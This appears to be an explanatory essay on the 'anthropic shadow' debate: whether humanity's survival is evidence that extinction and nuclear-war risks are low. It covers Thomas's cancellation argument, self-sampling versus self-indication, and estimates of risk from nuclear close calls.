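One might object that a barking dog, unlike a fatal eruption, doesn't affect whether anyone exists to count the heads. Thomas answers with two characters, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. A fatal eruption on Earth would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's, so Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack can know everything she knows about Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that each knows which of the two they are, which seems unrelated to how often volcanoes erupt. Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption, but Thomas argues that he can still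 draw Jill's conclusion, because people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

Human survival differs from a safety record in which nobody reports accidents. Someone reading that record would see no accidents listed whether or not any had happened, but nobody would be left to read human history after extinction. A person who can read that history therefore learns that humanity has not gone extinct, which is more likely if the danger is low.

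Survival, like any clean record, does not prove that the risk is zero. Thomas points out that an estimate of zero will probably be too low, but for reasons unrelated to anyone's existence.

If Thomas is right, the earlier corrections were unnecessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans develop science, and asked what the length of human history adds. But humans' survival for long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, even the model with a fixed 200,000-year wait gives the original limits. For vacuum decay, our region's survival for 13.7 billion years alone gives a minimum average time before decay of about 4.5 billion years, a stronger result than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

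### How this differs from ordinary survivorship bias

Wald knew how many aircraft had set out, but nobody has a list of the planets where life died out before it could become intelligent. In that respect, the anthropic shadow looks like the worst possible case of survivorship bias.

Survivors, however, mislead people mainly because of how they enter a sample. Thomas imagines a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher learns almost nothing about the diet from this, having looked for people who had lived to 100, some of whom would have turned up even if the diet were bad. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, the list of survivors would be the same, but it would be excellent evidence for the diet.

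Our position looks more like the second study, because humanity did not choose Earth from a list of planets that had survived. But it doesn't match either study exactly, because nobody chose Earth in advance and waited to see what happened to it.

Ordinary survivorship bias does arise if people treat Earth as a typical planet. Suppose half of all planets are safe, and the other half are so dangerous that life survives on only one in ten of them. Of 1,000 planets, 550 will have survivors, and 500 of those are safe. Survivors should be about 91% confident that their own planet is safe, but they would be wrong to conclude that 91% of all planets are safe. Ćirković's original warning against judging other planets by Earth's history can therefore be right even if Thomas is right about the danger to Earth.

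### Whether existing counts as evidence

The remaining disagreement is about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers have two main proposals. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from some group of observers, called their reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their existence as evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist.

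*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) uses prisons and urns to show why such choices matter. A full prison has one block of two cells and another of six. A prisoner who learns only that her cell is number 2 has no reason to favour either block, since each has one cell with that number. In the urn case, someone picks at random between an urn of two numbered balls and an urn of six, then draws ball number 2. The small urn is three times as likely to be the one picked, because one in two of its balls is number 2, compared with one in six in the large urn. Self-indication treats possible people like the prisoners, while self-sampling treats them like the balls, with a possible world in place of each urn.

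To see how this affects the shadow, suppose a planet's history has two periods, and two hypotheses about it are equally likely. On the safe hypothesis, nothing can end life there. On the dangerous one, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of ending life after the first period. One person lives in each period unless life has already ended. You are alive in the second period. How likely is the dangerous hypothesis?

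If your survival counts as ordinary evidence, the answer is one third, because you were half as likely to survive if the dangerous hypothesis is true. If your survival doesn't count as evidence, as in the strongest version of the shadow, the answer is still one half. The table shows what each assumption implies for one such planet and for very many equally dangerous ones.

| Assumption | One planet | Very many planets |
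|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 33% | 33% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 33% | 40% |
| Self-sampling only from people in the second period | 33% | 50% |

With one planet, everyone gets the ordinary answer. There is a 25% chance that the planet is dangerous and survives, and a 50% chance that it is safe, so after survival the odds of dangerous to safe are 1 to 2. Trammell gave much the same example in a comment on Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which shares its title with the Thomas paper it discusses. Trammell noted that keeping the answer at 50% would require a principle that, as far as Trammell knew, nobody defends. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* makes a similar argument under the self-sampling assumption, using the Cold War as its example.

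Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that the existence of other planets can change the result. If there are very many planets and they are dangerous, half of them survive, so a third of all people live in the second period. If the planets are safe, half of all people do. Finding yourself in the second period is then only mild evidence of safety, because the odds of danger to safety are 1/3 to 1/2, which gives a 40% chance that the planets are dangerous. If your reference class contains only people in the second period, finding yourself there is no evidence at all, and the anthropic shadow applies in full.

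That last choice is hard to justify. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had already made a version of Thomas's cancellation argument and concluded that many worlds could preserve the anthropic shadow only with a strange reference class. Finnveden added that the effect shrinks if the reference class includes many people whose existence does not depend on the catastrophe. It also disappears if the universe contains a known mixture of safe and dangerous planets, because the only uncertainty is then which kind you live on.

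Both assumptions have consequences that are hard to accept. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think, because being among the first hundred billion or so people would be surprising if trillions were still to come. Self-indication implies that a theory with a trillion times as many observers as its rival is a trillion times as likely, before anyone runs an experiment. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) offers an alternative that avoids reference classes.

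Thomas prefers not to rely on any of these principles. Thomas argues that in ordinary situations people should match their expectations to the known chances, and that it would be odd if the right way to think about a coin toss depended on how many people would be born as a result. This position is reasonable, but someone committed to self-sampling could disagree with it.

### Objections to the cancellation

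In another comment on Rose's post, Will Howard objected that survivors would make predictably bad decisions. In Howard's game, players draw balls from a jar and lose if they draw a red one. Those who survive many rounds can draw again or accept a fixed 10% risk of losing. Howard argued that players who treat their survival as evidence will always draw again, even if the jar is dangerous, because everyone who reaches the decision has seen only safe draws.

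Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. A simpler version of the game shows why. Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 1%. After ten rounds, about 107 of the first group and 904 of the second are still playing. If all of them draw again, about 3% will lose, compared with 10% if they take the fixed risk. The 107 players with dangerous jars would be safer taking the fixed risk, but they cannot know which group they are in, and drawing again is the best policy for survivors as a whole.

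Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow and rejects the reply that self-indication cancels it. Turchin expects the bias to shorten Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which would still leave at least millions of years. The greater worry is what Turchin calls anthropic fragility. If Earth has only been lucky, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action such as extra warming could trigger it.

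If Thomas is right, long survival makes it less likely that Earth was merely lucky. But part of Turchin's worry does not depend on the anthropic shadow. Despite its long survival, Earth may still be vulnerable to something that has never happened before, and its past cannot show how it would respond.

### What nuclear close calls reveal

People often apply the anthropic shadow to the Cold War. The forum post *We live in the luckiest timeline* lists nuclear close calls and argues that we can learn "basically zero" from our survival about the probability of existential risks. Well-known close calls include the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and a false alarm in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was probably an error.

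The podcast host Julia Galef, quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, said she would have given many of these incidents about a 25% chance of leading to war. She doubted her estimates because, taken together, they would make the absence of a war very surprising. With ten such incidents, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 0.75¹⁰, or less than 6%.

Her doubt is justified if survival counts as evidence. Suppose we initially think the chance of an incident causing a war is equally likely to be 25% or 2%. Ten incidents without a war are about 15 times as likely if the chance is 2%, so our average estimate for the next incident falls from 13.5% to 3.5%. If an incident happens every four years, the annual risk is then about 0.9%, which is still alarming but much lower than the 3.4% we would have calculated without the outcomes.

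Many close calls therefore suggest that dangerous situations are common, while the absence of war suggests that each was less dangerous than it looked. Discovering more close calls need not change the total risk much. If ten more had stayed secret, close calls would be twice as frequent as the known record shows, but 20 safe outcomes would lower the estimated chance of war from each one to about 2.1%. The annual risk would rise only to about 1.1%.

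The shadow is a poor explanation for the absence of nuclear war even if Thomas is wrong, because a war would probably leave survivors. Suppose each of the ten incidents had a 25% chance of causing a war, and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving such a war. Then about 94% of the possible worlds that still had people would have had a nuclear war, and the survivors would know about it. Only about 6% would have had no war, so the need for survivors would do little to explain why our world is one of them.

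*Nuclear fine tuning: how many worlds have been destroyed* argues that the bias also applies to catastrophes that only shrink the population. If a war left one tenth as many people, a randomly chosen person would be more likely to live in a world where the war didn't happen. The surviving share of the population in effect replaces Q in Ćirković's formula. But someone who treats a large population as evidence that no war happened should also treat it as evidence that wars are rare. Under self-indication, the two effects cancel, as they do for extinction.

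The limits on extinction risk drawn from human history do not cover nuclear war, because nuclear weapons did not exist for almost all of that history. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

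Dynomight argues in *Datasets that change the odds you exist* that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower our estimate of the risk. Dynomight compares this to someone who juggles chainsaws while climbing without a rope and, after a few months without an accident, declares it safe. Those months are some evidence of safety, but they don't outweigh the strong reasons for thinking the hobby deadly.

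Sixty-two years without war is evidence against a high annual risk, but it does little to distinguish between lower ones. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 4%, so a risk that high now looks unlikely. The chance would be 54% at 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%. The record therefore favours the 0.1% risk over the 1% risk by less than 2 to 1, although one is ten times the other. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to find out how many more safeguards would have had to fail in each close call before a war began.
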